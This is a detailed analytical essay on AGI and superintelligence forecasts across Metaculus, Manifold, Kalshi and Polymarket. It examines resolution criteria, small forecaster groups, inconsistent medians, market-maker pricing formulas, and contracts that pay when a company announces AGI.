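These tests may not matter, because the question resolves "according to widespread media and historical consensus". A commenter on Grilo's post argued that such a consensus doesn't require the automation of even one occupation. Grilo answered that the definition points clearly to full automation. The definition sets an extremely high standard, but the journalists and historians whose opinions decide the outcome don't have to apply it. On the weakly general question, the question's author and two experts can vote if people dispute a claim. For the superintelligence question, Metaculus staff would presumably have to judge when enough newspapers agree, and a newspaper might call a system superintelligent because its developer does.

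The bet could also be settled late if the public is strict about what counts as superintelligence. Another commenter imagined a superintelligence that exists in 2027 and quietly takes on harder and harder work, but that people don't recognise as superintelligent until 2030. Anyone who had bet on 2027 would be right about the technology and still lose Grilo's bet. The commenter added that winning also requires Metaculus to survive and to keep the question's wording unchanged.

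The starting point is also a problem, because, as a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noted, an interval measured from weakly general AI inherits all the ambiguity of that milestone. Grilo replied that his bet concerned only the date of superintelligence and that no money would change hands if the question resolved ambiguously. That answers the objection for the bet but not for the forecasts, which need both dates. The weakly general question resolves to the day on which developers first described the system that met its criteria. If the judges pick a system announced 18 months earlier than most people had assumed, the interval grows by 18 months even if the date of superintelligence stays the same.

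Even much narrower questions comparing people and machines can go unresolved. 185 Metaculus users forecast when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, which the platform itself scores. Their median forecast was August 2032, but Metaculus annulled the question.

### The readings and who supplied them

The table gives the forecasts in months after weakly general AI, with quartiles in brackets and a dash where a figure is missing. The forecasts all come from copies of Metaculus pages that are dated or can be dated.

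| Date | Superintelligent AI | Forecasters | Superintelligent oracle | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 48 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.5–119.1) | 231 |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) | 233 |
| Jul 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | 320 | – | – |
| About 25 Oct 2025 | 32.6 | 332 | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 240 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 332 | – | – |
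| Oct–Nov 2025 | – | – | 21.2 | 239 |
| After 20 Jun 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | 357 | – | – |

The median for superintelligent AI fell by about a third between November 2024 and the last reading, while the oracle median hardly moved over the year to late 2025. The copies of Barnett's page include the forecasts but not the resolution criteria, so the oracle figures are harder to interpret.

Far fewer people forecast these intervals than forecast the date they start from. The question on weakly general AI has about 1,800 forecasters, five times as many as the question on superintelligent AI and more than seven times as many as the one on the oracle. In the nearly two years the table covers, the question on superintelligent AI gained only 74 forecasters, or three to four a month. The oracle question gained about nine in a year.

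Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which makes the effective group even smaller. Of the 357 forecasts, roughly the newest 25 carry half of the total weight, and 25 people joined between late October 2025 and the last reading. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated in that period, these newcomers would have had about as much influence on the 28.1-month figure as the other 332 people together. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, so this is an extreme case, but the fall from 32.8 to 28.1 months could have happened without a general change of opinion.

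The oracle's upper quartile is a clearer sign of how easily a few people can move these numbers. Between early 2025 and late October, it rose about five years, from 98 to 159 months, while the number of forecasters rose from 233 to 240. The newest seven of 240 forecasts carry more than a fifth of the weight, so a few newcomers who expected long intervals, or a few existing users who changed their forecasts, could have caused most of the increase.

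The two series at least imply the same order, with oracle superintelligence arriving before general superintelligence. Haifisch asked forecasters about this order directly in *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* In autumn 2024, 149 forecasters gave a median probability of 77% and a mean of 70% that the oracle would come first. At about the same time, the median forecast on Metaculus was 20.8 months from AGI to the oracle and 48 months from AGI to superintelligent AI. By October 2025, the difference between the two medians had shrunk from 27 months to 10.

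### Do the medians fit together?

With the latest figures, adding the interval to the date for weakly general AI, the natural way to get a calendar date for superintelligence, puts superintelligence ten months before the median date for the first general AI. The weakly general AI date of 3 September 2027 plus 28.1 months is early January 2030, and the median for the first general AI is 8 November 2030.

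This order looks impossible. By casens's definition, a superintelligent AI can do anything that the best humans could do in 2021, which includes everything in the tests for general AI. General AI must therefore arrive no later than superintelligence, so a consistent forecaster's median for general AI can't be later than her median for superintelligence.

The order is the same in earlier readings, but the size of the gap varies widely. The last column shows how much earlier the sum is than the median for general AI. In the first row, the general AI figure comes from an undated copy made before February 2025.

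| Date | Weakly general AI | Interval in months | Sum | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | 2 Oct 2027 | 42.2 | Apr 2031 | 29 Nov 2031 | 8 months |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 29.9 | Oct 2029 | Jul 2032 | 33 months |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 32.8 | Jul 2030 | Jun 2033 | 35 months |
| After 20 Jun 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 28.1 | Jan 2030 | 8 Nov 2030 | 10 months |

Forum users noticed the problem years ago, when it was much larger. One was puzzled that Metaculus forecast general AI for 2038, eleven years after weakly general AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Counting those ten months from weakly general AI would put superintelligence about ten years before general AI. Another user replied that the forecasts were inconsistent, and that people had pointed this out at least twice before without anyone correcting it.

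A good objection to this test, however, is that medians do not generally add. Suppose one event will happen in 1, 2 or 6 years, and a second will follow 1, 2 or 6 years later, with each option equally likely. Each wait has a median of 2 years, so the medians sum to 4. But if the waits are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. When both waits have a long tail of late possibilities, as the Metaculus forecasts do, adding the medians usually gives too early a date.

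One can check how much this matters using the published quartiles. They divide each forecast into four equally likely parts, so if the date of weakly general AI and the interval from then to superintelligence are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations. Superintelligence arrives before 8 November 2030, the median date for general AI, in five of these and after it in another five. The remaining six could fall on either side of that date, so the chance of superintelligence by then is between 31% and 69%. Smooth curves drawn through the quartiles put the chance at roughly 43% and the median for superintelligence in early 2032. That is more than a year after the median for general AI, so the latest numbers are consistent if the date and the interval are independent.

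The October 2025 numbers are harder to reconcile. The same calculation gives a median for superintelligence of about mid-2033, which is also the median for general AI. A forecaster could consistently hold both views only if she thought there was almost no chance that general AI would exist without superintelligence around mid-2033. The objection therefore explains most of the three-year gap in that row, but some conflict remains because few people believe this.

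The result also depends on the two waits being independent. If a short first wait always goes with a short second wait, the totals in the example are 2, 4 and 12 years, and the median is 4, exactly the sum of the medians. A forecaster may well expect something like this, since rapid progress would bring both milestones forward. The simple sum is then nearly right and the inconsistency returns. But a long first wait could also go with a short second one. The weakly general question could stay open for years only because nobody runs a suitable Turing test or meets the clause on training data, and by the time it resolved, AI might be close to superintelligent. We can't tell from the published medians which pattern the forecasters had in mind.

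Another possible explanation is that different groups of people answered the questions. About 1,900 people forecast general AI and 357 forecast the interval to superintelligence. Suppose the 357 all expect general AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030, while most of the others expect general AI in 2032 and have not forecast superintelligence. Everyone's beliefs would be consistent, but the published medians would still put superintelligence first. The contradiction would come from combining the two groups' answers. Someone who quotes "AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030, according to Metaculus" would be combining answers in the same way.

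A third defence is that the criteria for general AI, which Longterm Wiki preserved, require "general robotic capabilities", and hardware may take longer than software. This is a weak explanation for superintelligence coming first, because casens's definition of superintelligence also covers cooking and physical sports. It works only for forecasters who think that designing a robot is enough for superintelligence, while general AI requires a real robot that assembles a model car. Even they would need to explain why, once an AI could design a robot footballer, it would take long for somebody to use it to produce a robot that could assemble the car.

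The test shows that the three medians can't be combined into a timeline without assumptions that Metaculus does not publish. It does not prove that Metaculus forecasters contradict themselves, though these defences probably can't explain the gap of about ten years in the older figures.

An inconsistency can also last longer on Metaculus than on an exchange. If traders priced superintelligence by 2030 above general AI by 2030, anyone could buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one and expect a profit whatever happened. Such trades would correct the mispricing. A Metaculus user who notices the same mistake can only change her own forecast or write a comment. She may eventually earn a better score than the others, but the questions could stay open for decades.

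### Five years after AGI

Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. These are more conditional than the question about the time from AGI to superintelligence, since nobody can answer them until five years after AGI arrives. The table lists eleven of them from the same copy as the 28.1-month reading, with quartiles in brackets.

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters |
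|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% | 168 |
| Someone has uploaded a human mind to a computer | 4.5% | 85 |
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion (8.4–9.28) | 41 |
| An AI company has had to share a windfall under a prior pledge | 1% | 41 |
| Average annual growth of the world economy | 7.4% (3.4–11.6) | 35 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.5% (3.2–8.3) | 35 |
| US inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 48.7 (39.8–58.7) | 29 |
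| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% (17.7–55.6) | 28 |
| World GDP per person, biological humans only | $25,700 (19,000–36,200) | 18 |
| World GDP per person, including digital humans | $23,800 (17,900–33,700) | 17 |
| Yearly deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 (40.9–103) | 14 |

The typical question in this list has 35 forecasters, a tenth of the number on superintelligent AI and a fiftieth of the number on weakly general AI. By comparison, 99 people forecast how full Italy's natural gas storage would be on 15 May 2026, more than for any question in this list except the one on human extinction, and 755 forecast the highest score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. People seem to prefer questions that resolve soon.

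Conditionality explains only part of the low participation. The extinction question depends on AGI as much as the infectious disease question does, but it has twelve times as many forecasters. Extinction is a more gripping subject, and a yes-or-no question takes a single number, while forecasting the disease death rate requires a full probability distribution and some knowledge of current mortality. The yes-or-no questions in the table have 41 to 168 forecasters, and the numerical ones have 14 to 41.

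With groups this small, the recency weights make the result depend mostly on a few forecasts. The newest four of 14 forecasts carry more than half of the weight, as do the newest six or so of 28. A newspaper might quote the employment figure, because a ratio of 39.7% would mean that about a third of the Americans who now have jobs would no longer have them. But the figure could change substantially if half a dozen people entered new forecasts on the same afternoon.

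Because the questions are conditional on AGI, each answer also depends on when the forecaster expects AGI to arrive. World population, poverty and GDP five years after AGI will depend on whether it arrives in 2028 or 2058, so two forecasters who agree about its effects could give different answers because they disagree about its date. On the extinction question, forecasters can't earn points for correctly giving a high probability, because no one would be left to award them.

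### Quartiles that differ fourteenfold

The interval to superintelligence is among the most uncertain of these small-group forecasts. In the latest forecast, forecasters collectively give a 25% chance that superintelligence will arrive within 8.45 months of weakly general AI and a 25% chance that it will take 117 months (nearly ten years) or more. The upper quartile is almost 14 times the lower. This ratio was about 12 in November 2024 and between 14 and 15 during 2025, so the range did not narrow as more capable models arrived and 74 more forecasters took part. For the oracle, the ratio reached 32 in October 2025.

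With a spread this wide, the choice between median and mean matters more than most changes in opinion. In July 2025, the median forecast for the time from AGI to superintelligence was 29.9 months, or about two and a half years, but forecasters put 12.1% of their probability on more than 600 months. That part alone adds at least 73 months to the mean. Counting every other part of the curve at the shortest interval it could represent brings the mean to at least 97 months, or just over eight years.

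The lower quartile is more useful than the median to a government that is preparing for the period after AGI and needs to know whether it will have time to pass a law. It implies about a one-in-four chance of having less than nine months. The median is useful for an even-money bet but is little help with that question, and neither number describes what will typically happen.

Forecasters cut the expected wait by a third, from 42.2 to 28.1 months, but the spread makes this change look less important. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, the fall covers only about a sixth of the distance between the latest quartiles. Nearly all of the intervals that forecasters considered plausible in 2024 remained plausible in 2026.

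The published figures do not show whether most of the 357 forecasters are very unsure or are split into two confident camps. One camp might expect an AI that passes the four tests to speed up AI research and bring superintelligence within months, while the other might think the tests are easy and superintelligence is decades away. If there are two camps, a slight shift in the balance between them could move the median by years.

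## Manifold's AGI market and its polls without a definition

A play-money market called *AGI When?*, in which about 1,100 people have traded, sets the date on the Big Clock on Manifold's AI page. The market has an answer for each year up to 2049–2050 and resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a demanding Turing test. The "expected" year in its headline was 2032 early on, then 2034 and later 2046. The twelve-year move from 2034 to 2046 doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what the 1,100 traders believed about AI, because a market price can move that far for much smaller reasons.

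The rules are still a draft. The creator's two models for the test are a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett and a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A computer passes the test in the bet if the judges can't reliably identify it as a computer. Barnett's version requires the judges and the human participants to all try in good faith to expose the machine. One trader wondered how many judges "reliably" would require, since a committee might want more evidence than two out of three.

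Another trader asked who was organising the tests and was told that probably nobody was. A third trader believed that the website hosting the bet was committed to a test in 2029, but that no developer would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands. Kurzweil or Kapor might also concede without a test, which one trader considered the most likely way for any of these markets to resolve.

In spring 2025, Manifold traders discussed an experiment in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. One trader bet 150 mana, the site's play money, on the answer 2025–2026. He conceded that the chats lasted only five minutes and that he expected the market to require two hours or more. Another replied that the judges must have been poor, because a coin toss would have picked the machine only half the time.

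The creator wanted the market to show the Manifold community's median prediction, but the headline figure is a mean of the years weighted by their prices. When the headline was 2031, a trader noticed that the prices of 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The other 38% must have averaged roughly 2037. Traders also treat the last answer as "2049 or later", so its price also covers forecasts of 2100 or never.

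The total amount traded can only grow, so it puts the readings in order.

| Mana traded | Date | Expected year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650,000 | After September 2024 | 2032 | Manifold |
| 970,000 | About April 2025 | 2031 | Manifold |
| 980,000 | After April 2025 | 2034 | Manifold |
| 1.1 million | Probably before February 2026 | 2046 | Manifold |
| 1.1 million | After 2 February 2026 | 2038 | Manifold |
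| 1.1 million | After 2 February 2026 | 2036 | Manifold |

The 2046 reading lacks the comments from February 2026 that appear with the last two readings, so it probably came before them. Those two have the same comments and rounded volume, so either could be the earlier one. The table also misses at least one swing. In early 2025 a trader asked why the expected year had just gone from 2027 to 2029, so between the first two rows it must have fallen by five years and then risen most of the way back.

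### How a formula sets the price

Manifold's *Maniswap* explains how the site's automated market maker sets the price on a yes-or-no question. The market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares. One YES share and one NO share together pay 1 mana whichever way the question resolves, so the market maker can create a pair for every mana it receives.

Suppose a trader bets 100 mana on YES. The market maker creates 100 YES and 100 NO shares and adds them all to the pool. It then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to its value before the bet. With y YES shares and n NO shares in the pool, the rule is

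y × n = k, and the price of YES = n/(y + n)

where k stays constant. The bet leaves fewer YES shares and more NO shares in the pool, so the price of YES rises. How far it rises depends on the size of the pool.

| | Large pool | Small pool |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of each kind before the bet | 1,000 | 100 |
| Price of YES before the bet | 50% | 50% |
| k | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| NO shares after a bet of 100 mana | 1,100 | 200 |
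| YES shares left in the pool | 909 | 50 |
| YES shares the trader receives | 191 | 150 |
| Average price she pays | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Price of YES after the bet | 55% | 80% |

A 100-mana bet moves one market by five percentage points and the other by thirty, so a reader who sees only the 80% can't tell whether many people were persuaded or one person made a modest bet.

The cost of any move follows from the same rule. If the odds are the price divided by one minus the price, then n = √k × √odds. A bet on YES adds exactly its own amount to n, so

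cost = √k × (√new odds − √old odds).

With 1,000 shares on each side at even odds, √k is 1,000, and raising the price from 20% to 80% costs 1,500 mana. With 100 shares on each side, it costs 150 mana.

A trader who thinks the small market was right at 50% can profit by correcting the price. She bets 50 mana on NO, receives 150 NO shares and brings the price back to 50%. If the true probability is 50%, her shares are worth 75 mana on average, for an expected profit of 25 mana. Selling immediately would reverse the price change and return only her 50 mana, so she has to wait until the market resolves or other traders push the price further in her favour.

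That is a poor reward on a market that may stay open until 2049. Mana also loses value. One user estimated in a post on Manifold (2025) that 100 mana in 2023 was worth about as much as 1,000 in October 2025. A correct long-range bet pays a fixed number of mana, so inflation at that rate would wipe out almost any profit.

Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* describes markets with larger pools as typically more trustworthy, partly because one person's big bet can't skew them as easily. But correcting a wrong price also takes more mana in a larger pool, so the extra liquidity helps only if some well-informed traders are willing to bet enough.

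Manifold's current rule differs slightly from the simple one. According to the same user's post, yes-or-no markets use a weighted version:

y^p × n^(1−p) = k, and the price of YES = pn/(pn + (1−p)y)

The creator sets the weight p to the opening probability and can put equal numbers of YES and NO shares into the pool. Under the simple rule, a creator with 100 mana opening a market at 33% can use 100 YES shares but only 50 of the NO shares. The two rules are identical when p is 0.5, so the examples in the table also hold for a current market that opens at 50%. The rules differ most for unlikely events. In a market that opens at 10% with 100 mana from the creator, a bet of 10 mana on YES raises the price to 29% under the simple rule and to 22% under the weighted one.

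Multiple-choice markets keep p fixed at 0.5, so each answer has a simple constant-product pool. The site automatically trades between the pools to make the prices add up to 100%. *AGI When?*, which has an answer for each year, appears to work this way. In a comment under *Designing prediction markets*, its author, who had at first disliked this arrangement, concluded that it was better in every way than a single formula for all the answers.

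Its drawback is that users lose much of the mana they add to the pools later. In the post's example, with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%, adding 1,000 mana raises the value of the pools by only 377, because the site discards 778 YES shares that it can't use at those prices. This makes it expensive to deepen a market in which one answer dominates.

### What could have moved the clock to 2046

When the expected year in *AGI When?* was 2046, one answer must have held most of the probability. If the rest of the probability still averaged 2034, traders had put about 80% on the last answer. If traders had no idea which year to choose and gave every year from 2026 to 2049 the same price, the expected year would be between 2037 and 2038, which is close to the later readings of 2038 and 2036.

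The limit on the range cannot have caused the jump by itself, because counting 2100 as 2049 makes the mean earlier. But it makes 2049 a natural bet for traders who expect no adequate test. In February 2026 a trader sold his shares and called the market "fundamentally flawed", because he expected to wait years for a model built to pass as human. If enough others had reached this conclusion earlier, the 2046 figure was mostly a forecast about Turing tests. That would explain the rise but not the fall to 2038 and 2036 soon after.

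A few large bets could explain both. Traders exchanged somewhere between 65,000 and 175,000 mana from the 2034 reading to the 2046 reading. If the pool behind the last answer was like the large one in the table, raising that answer's price from 10% to 80% would cost about 1,700 mana, plus the cost of the automatic trades in the other answers. A pool ten times as deep would require 17,000. Both amounts are well below the volume traded, though traders who disagreed may have bet the other way and made the move more expensive.

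An early trader complained on Manifold that one player could swing the expected year unless others were ready to reverse the move. He cited the price of 2043, which was three times that of 2042 or 2044 and made no sense as a forecast. The 2043 price jumped to 13% while he was writing.

A change of mechanism seems less likely, because according to the October 2025 post, multiple-choice markets have used p = 0.5 since Manifold introduced them in 2023, and the post mentions no recent change to the formula. The site could also have miscalculated the mean for a while. None of the traders who commented on the market explained the jump, and its cause remains unknown. Only the record of individual trades could show whether opinion changed generally or one trader made a large bet.

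People have nevertheless used the clock to make other forecasts. One user averaged it with two other countdowns and got three years and four months until AGI. One of the three numbers, 0.58 years, was that user's own extrapolation from percentages that the commentator Alan Thompson had posted on his website. Another user objected that the Manifold figure should already take the other sources into account.

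### Monthly polls on "weak AGI"

By the summer of 2024, Manifold users were also voting each month on whether weak AGI already existed. The poll didn't define AGI and specified only that a "weak" system didn't need to manipulate the physical world. A second poll, due to begin in September 2024, used almost the same wording for weak superintelligence and didn't define that either.

A user then created a market on the gap between the two polls. He presented it as a forecast of AI takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The count starts in the first month in which more people answer yes than no to the AGI question. The market resolves "no" if seven or more months pass before yes also wins the superintelligence poll. It resolves "yes" if the gap is shorter, or if yes wins a majority in the superintelligence poll first, which the creator called a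 contradiction.

When he created it, one third of respondents believed that weak AGI existed, and he projected from the trend that yes would win in February 2025. He didn't give the number of respondents, which makes the trend hard to judge. If 30 people had voted, six switching to yes would have created a majority.

A rule that depends on the first majority is also easy to trigger by chance. Suppose 45% of all users believe that weak AGI exists, and a fresh random group of 30 votes each month. Yes then has a 23% chance of winning in any given month and a 79% chance of winning at least once in six months. With 300 voters a month, the six-month chance falls to about 20%. In reality, many of the same people probably vote every month, which makes an accidental majority less likely, but the clock could still start or stop without any change in general opinion.

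The lack of a definition is a more serious problem. Everyone who voted in 2024 could try the same chatbots, so the third who said yes and the two thirds who said no probably disagreed mostly about what AGI means. A rising share of yes votes might come from better AI, looser use of the word or different people voting. The time between the two majorities could likewise be short because AI improved quickly, or because people who had accepted one vague term readily accepted the other.

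### Consensus or one person's criteria

The market's creator defended his approach by arguing that other prediction markets are less scientific because they use "arbitrary resolution criteria chosen by a single person", while his uses a community consensus. He has a point about arbitrary criteria. On Metaculus, a clause about SAT exams in the training data could keep the weakly general question open long after AI can do the mathematics. A poll avoids this problem because people can always vote.

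The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* gives a better version of the argument. People have proposed many criteria for AGI, and nobody knows which ones others will eventually accept, so he planned to repeat a poll every January and let future voters decide what the word means. This would show when the site's users start to call something AGI, but it would be less useful to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job.

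A poll doesn't remove the influence of a single person either, because somebody has to choose the wording and the schedule and keep posting it. Under the January market, a user reminded the creator that the 2024 poll was due and that he was on hiatus. Only six people had traded in that market, for a total of 533 mana. Its 13 answers had prices between 3% and 14%, not far from the 7.7% each would have if all were equally likely.

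The "consensus" is also only the majority view of a self-selected group, and some voters may own shares in the market that their votes will settle. The creator of the January market promised to exclude botted or manipulated results, but it is hard to tell a trader who votes for the answer that pays her from one who believes it. On balance, the defence justifies polls as a record of how people use the word, but it doesn't make them more scientific than fixed criteria, which at least let readers see what is required and decide whether it matters to them.

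A larger Manifold market, *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, shows how traders behave when a poll decides the outcome. It was based on a 2023 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that within two or three years an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a generally well-educated person. The market's creator planned a one-week poll at the end of 2025 on whether "AGI as smart as a 'generally educated human'" existed at that time. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's because it adds the word AGI, and a commenter suggested replacing it with "AI". When asked what "generally educated" meant, the creator suggested the median US citizen but left the interpretation to the voters.

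The price was 49% at one point in 2025, with 260 traders, and 7% late in the year, with 280 traders, according to Manifold. One trader bet on no "not because it won't happen, but rather because too few will admit it". Another predicted that people in 2023 would have called the AI of late 2025 AGI, but that by then the same people would say it wasn't true AGI. Others thought the claim was already true. The traders were betting on how other users would vote, so the fall in price is weak evidence that anyone had become less impressed by AI.

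### Authors who settle their own questions

On many Manifold markets, the person who wrote the question decides the outcome. According to Manifold's early *Guide to Market Types*, the creator can choose yes or no, cancel all the trades, or settle at a percentage. At 30%, for example, 100 YES shares pay 30 mana. Traders may have to predict both the creator's judgement and who will be judging when the market resolves.

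In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, the creator described AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can and promised to follow the general consensus on its definition. The creator later left the site, and on 2 November 2025 a moderator tied the market to another one on the year of AGI. If that other market resolves "no" for every year up to the deadline, this one will also resolve "no". If it resolves "yes", the moderators will look at the details. When checked later, the market had 309 traders and a probability of 3%.

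Before the moderator's note, a trader had asked why the price had dropped. One commenter answered that enthusiasm had faded as people used new models, though he noticed that the fall began before one of the releases he had in mind. Another suggested that traders had realised the creator was gone and expected moderators to be stricter; if so, the price fell because the market's judge had changed.

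Not all of the traders are human. In 2026 an account called CalibratedGhosts introduced itself under this market as three copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, running on their own since 8 February. It argued that AGI before 2027 was unlikely and said it had lost 100 mana betting on the Super Bowl. Metaculus normally leaves bots out of its community prediction, but on Manifold a bot's bet moves the price by the same formula as a person's.

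Some people don't bet when they distrust the judge. A commenter on Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, which had 268 traders, wrote that he would have liked to bet but couldn't accept a decision by "industry experts", whom he considered biased. The price then reflects only the views of people who accept the resolution rule or haven't thought about it.

The resolution of the seven-trader market on whether Metaculus's general AI question is too weak depends even more on one person's judgment. Its creator will resolve it to "yes" if he finds it absurd to call the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI, and to "no" if he feels comfortable doing so. If he is unsure, he may cancel the market or ask a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. His rough test is whether anything fundamental prevents the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting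 a war.

Traders had exchanged only 77 mana in total when the price was 76%. If the market opened at 50% with 100 shares on each side, which is what Manifold's early creation fee of 100 mana would buy, a single bet of 78 mana would have moved the price to 76%. The price is therefore no evidence that many people think the Metaculus criteria are too weak, although the criteria's defects are a good reason to think so.

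### Putting a number on intelligence

A scored definition avoids relying on either an undefined term or the author's feelings. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a published definition that averages scores in ten equally weighted areas of cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. A system counts as AGI if it is on sale to outside customers and the definition's authors, or a third party using a comparable method, score it above 95%. They have six months after its release to announce the score. Someone still has to choose the threshold and run the evaluation, but traders who disagree can at least discuss the same ten scores.

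A Manifold user tried a much simpler scale for superintelligence. *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* offers thresholds such as 200, 250, 460 and 2,280, the last being ten times the highest human IQ its author could find. The leading answer, at 41%, was "Other, or the highest maximum theoretical IQ". These percentages are prices in a market with eight traders and 134 mana of volume. At an earlier reading, the market had seven traders and 132 mana of volume, so about 2 mana was enough to raise the price of the answer 200 from 4% to 5%.

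Commenters objected that IQ expresses a person's rank among other people, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so doubling it has no meaning. About one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. For 250, it would be fewer than one in 10²³, and no test could be calibrated on people that rare. One commenter asked how anyone could distinguish an IQ of 250 from one of 300 when test-takers at both levels would solve every problem.

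Another objection is that IQ may not suit AI. It works as a summary for people because their abilities tend to go together, so someone with a large vocabulary is usually also good at reasoning. A language model can have an enormous vocabulary and still reason poorly. The author replied that a machine's IQ could be useful in the way an engine's horsepower is, even if a 500-horsepower engine doesn't match 500 horses. But horsepower measures one physical quantity, and the commenters argued that machine intelligence may not have a single quantity to measure.

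Even a perfect scale would not have made the market resolvable, because the author was asking how people should define superintelligence, which no future event can settle. The 41% is therefore not a probability, although it looks like the prices on markets that forecast a date.

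## Real-money contracts on AGI at Kalshi and Polymarket

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket can bet real money on AGI, but the best-known contracts pay out when a company says it has AGI. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the US derivatives regulator, lists a Kalshi contract from January 2024 as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Customers see the title "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", which leaves out "claim".

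Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the rule for Kalshi's contracts on that question, which users of Solflare's cryptocurrency wallet can trade. Each contract pays $1 if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by its deadline, and the latest deadline is 31 December 2029. The rule doesn't define AGI, and Kalshi uses only OpenAI as a source to verify the outcome.

Polymarket opened *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on 28 October 2025, and it closes on 31 December 2026. It repeats the wording of a contract for 2025, which is preserved on Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket's trades. That contract paid if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" an AGI by the deadline. Official information from OpenAI was the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counted. The rule doesn't define AGI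 either.

Kalshi has a broader contract on whether any company will announce AGI, with a stricter rule about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. A claim of an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system does not count. The company can be private if people can verify its identity and at least two news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile.

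In late 2025, The Information reported that both exchanges gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026. Mammoth Times (2026) gave Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2030 but described it as the probability that OpenAI "will achieve AGI". For spring 2026, three trackers recorded Polymarket's price: Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

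| Date | Exchange and announcer | Deadline | Price of Yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Both, OpenAI | End of 2026 | 11–15% | The Information |
| Early Feb 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2030 | 42% | Mammoth Times |
| 3 Apr 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2027 / 2028 / 2030 | 15% / 26% / 44% | Solflare |
| 27 Apr 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 16% | Struct |
| 18 May 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 14% | Orrery |
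| 3 Jun 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 12% | ClearMarket |
| 8 Jun 2026 | Kalshi, any company | Before 2029 / 2030 / 2031 | 64% / 71% / 73% | Solflare |

The fall on Polymarket from 16% to 12% is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed the same, the price would still have dropped to about 14% because fewer days remained. The gap between Kalshi's two contracts is much larger. For a 2030 deadline, traders in April put the chance at 44% for OpenAI, and traders in June put it at 71% for any company. Many more companies can trigger the broader contract, including start-ups that would welcome the publicity.

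All of these prices predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so they cannot show how traders reacted to it.

### A statement and a capability

Kalshi's OpenAI contract depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI, so its payout may not reflect what AI can do. Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI needs to raise money and announces AGI based on a model that writes excellent software but can't manage a month-long project. The contract would pay even though no machine could yet do most people's work. If by 2029 an OpenAI model could do almost any office job and employers were replacing whole departments, OpenAI's lawyers might still advise against the term AGI because regulators had attached duties to it. Without an announcement, the contract would pay nothing. It would also pay nothing if a different company built AGI first.

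OpenAI's reasons for using the term "AGI" have changed independently of its technology. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, certain payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that the companies rewrote the agreement on 27 April 2026 so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. This removed one financial motive for OpenAI to announce AGI, but it also removed a reason for Microsoft to contest an announcement, so the effect on the market contract's true probability isn't obvious.

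Traders have long understood that they are betting on a statement. In the comments on Manifold's market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user argued that OpenAI probably couldn't declare AGI for years because it reportedly had to reach $100 billion in profits first. Another replied that "they just have to claim it" for the market to resolve to yes.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra tested the wording of all these rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As Tech Trenches points out, the launch materials did not show that Astra meets this definition and left out results from GDPval, OpenAI's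 own test of economically valuable tasks.

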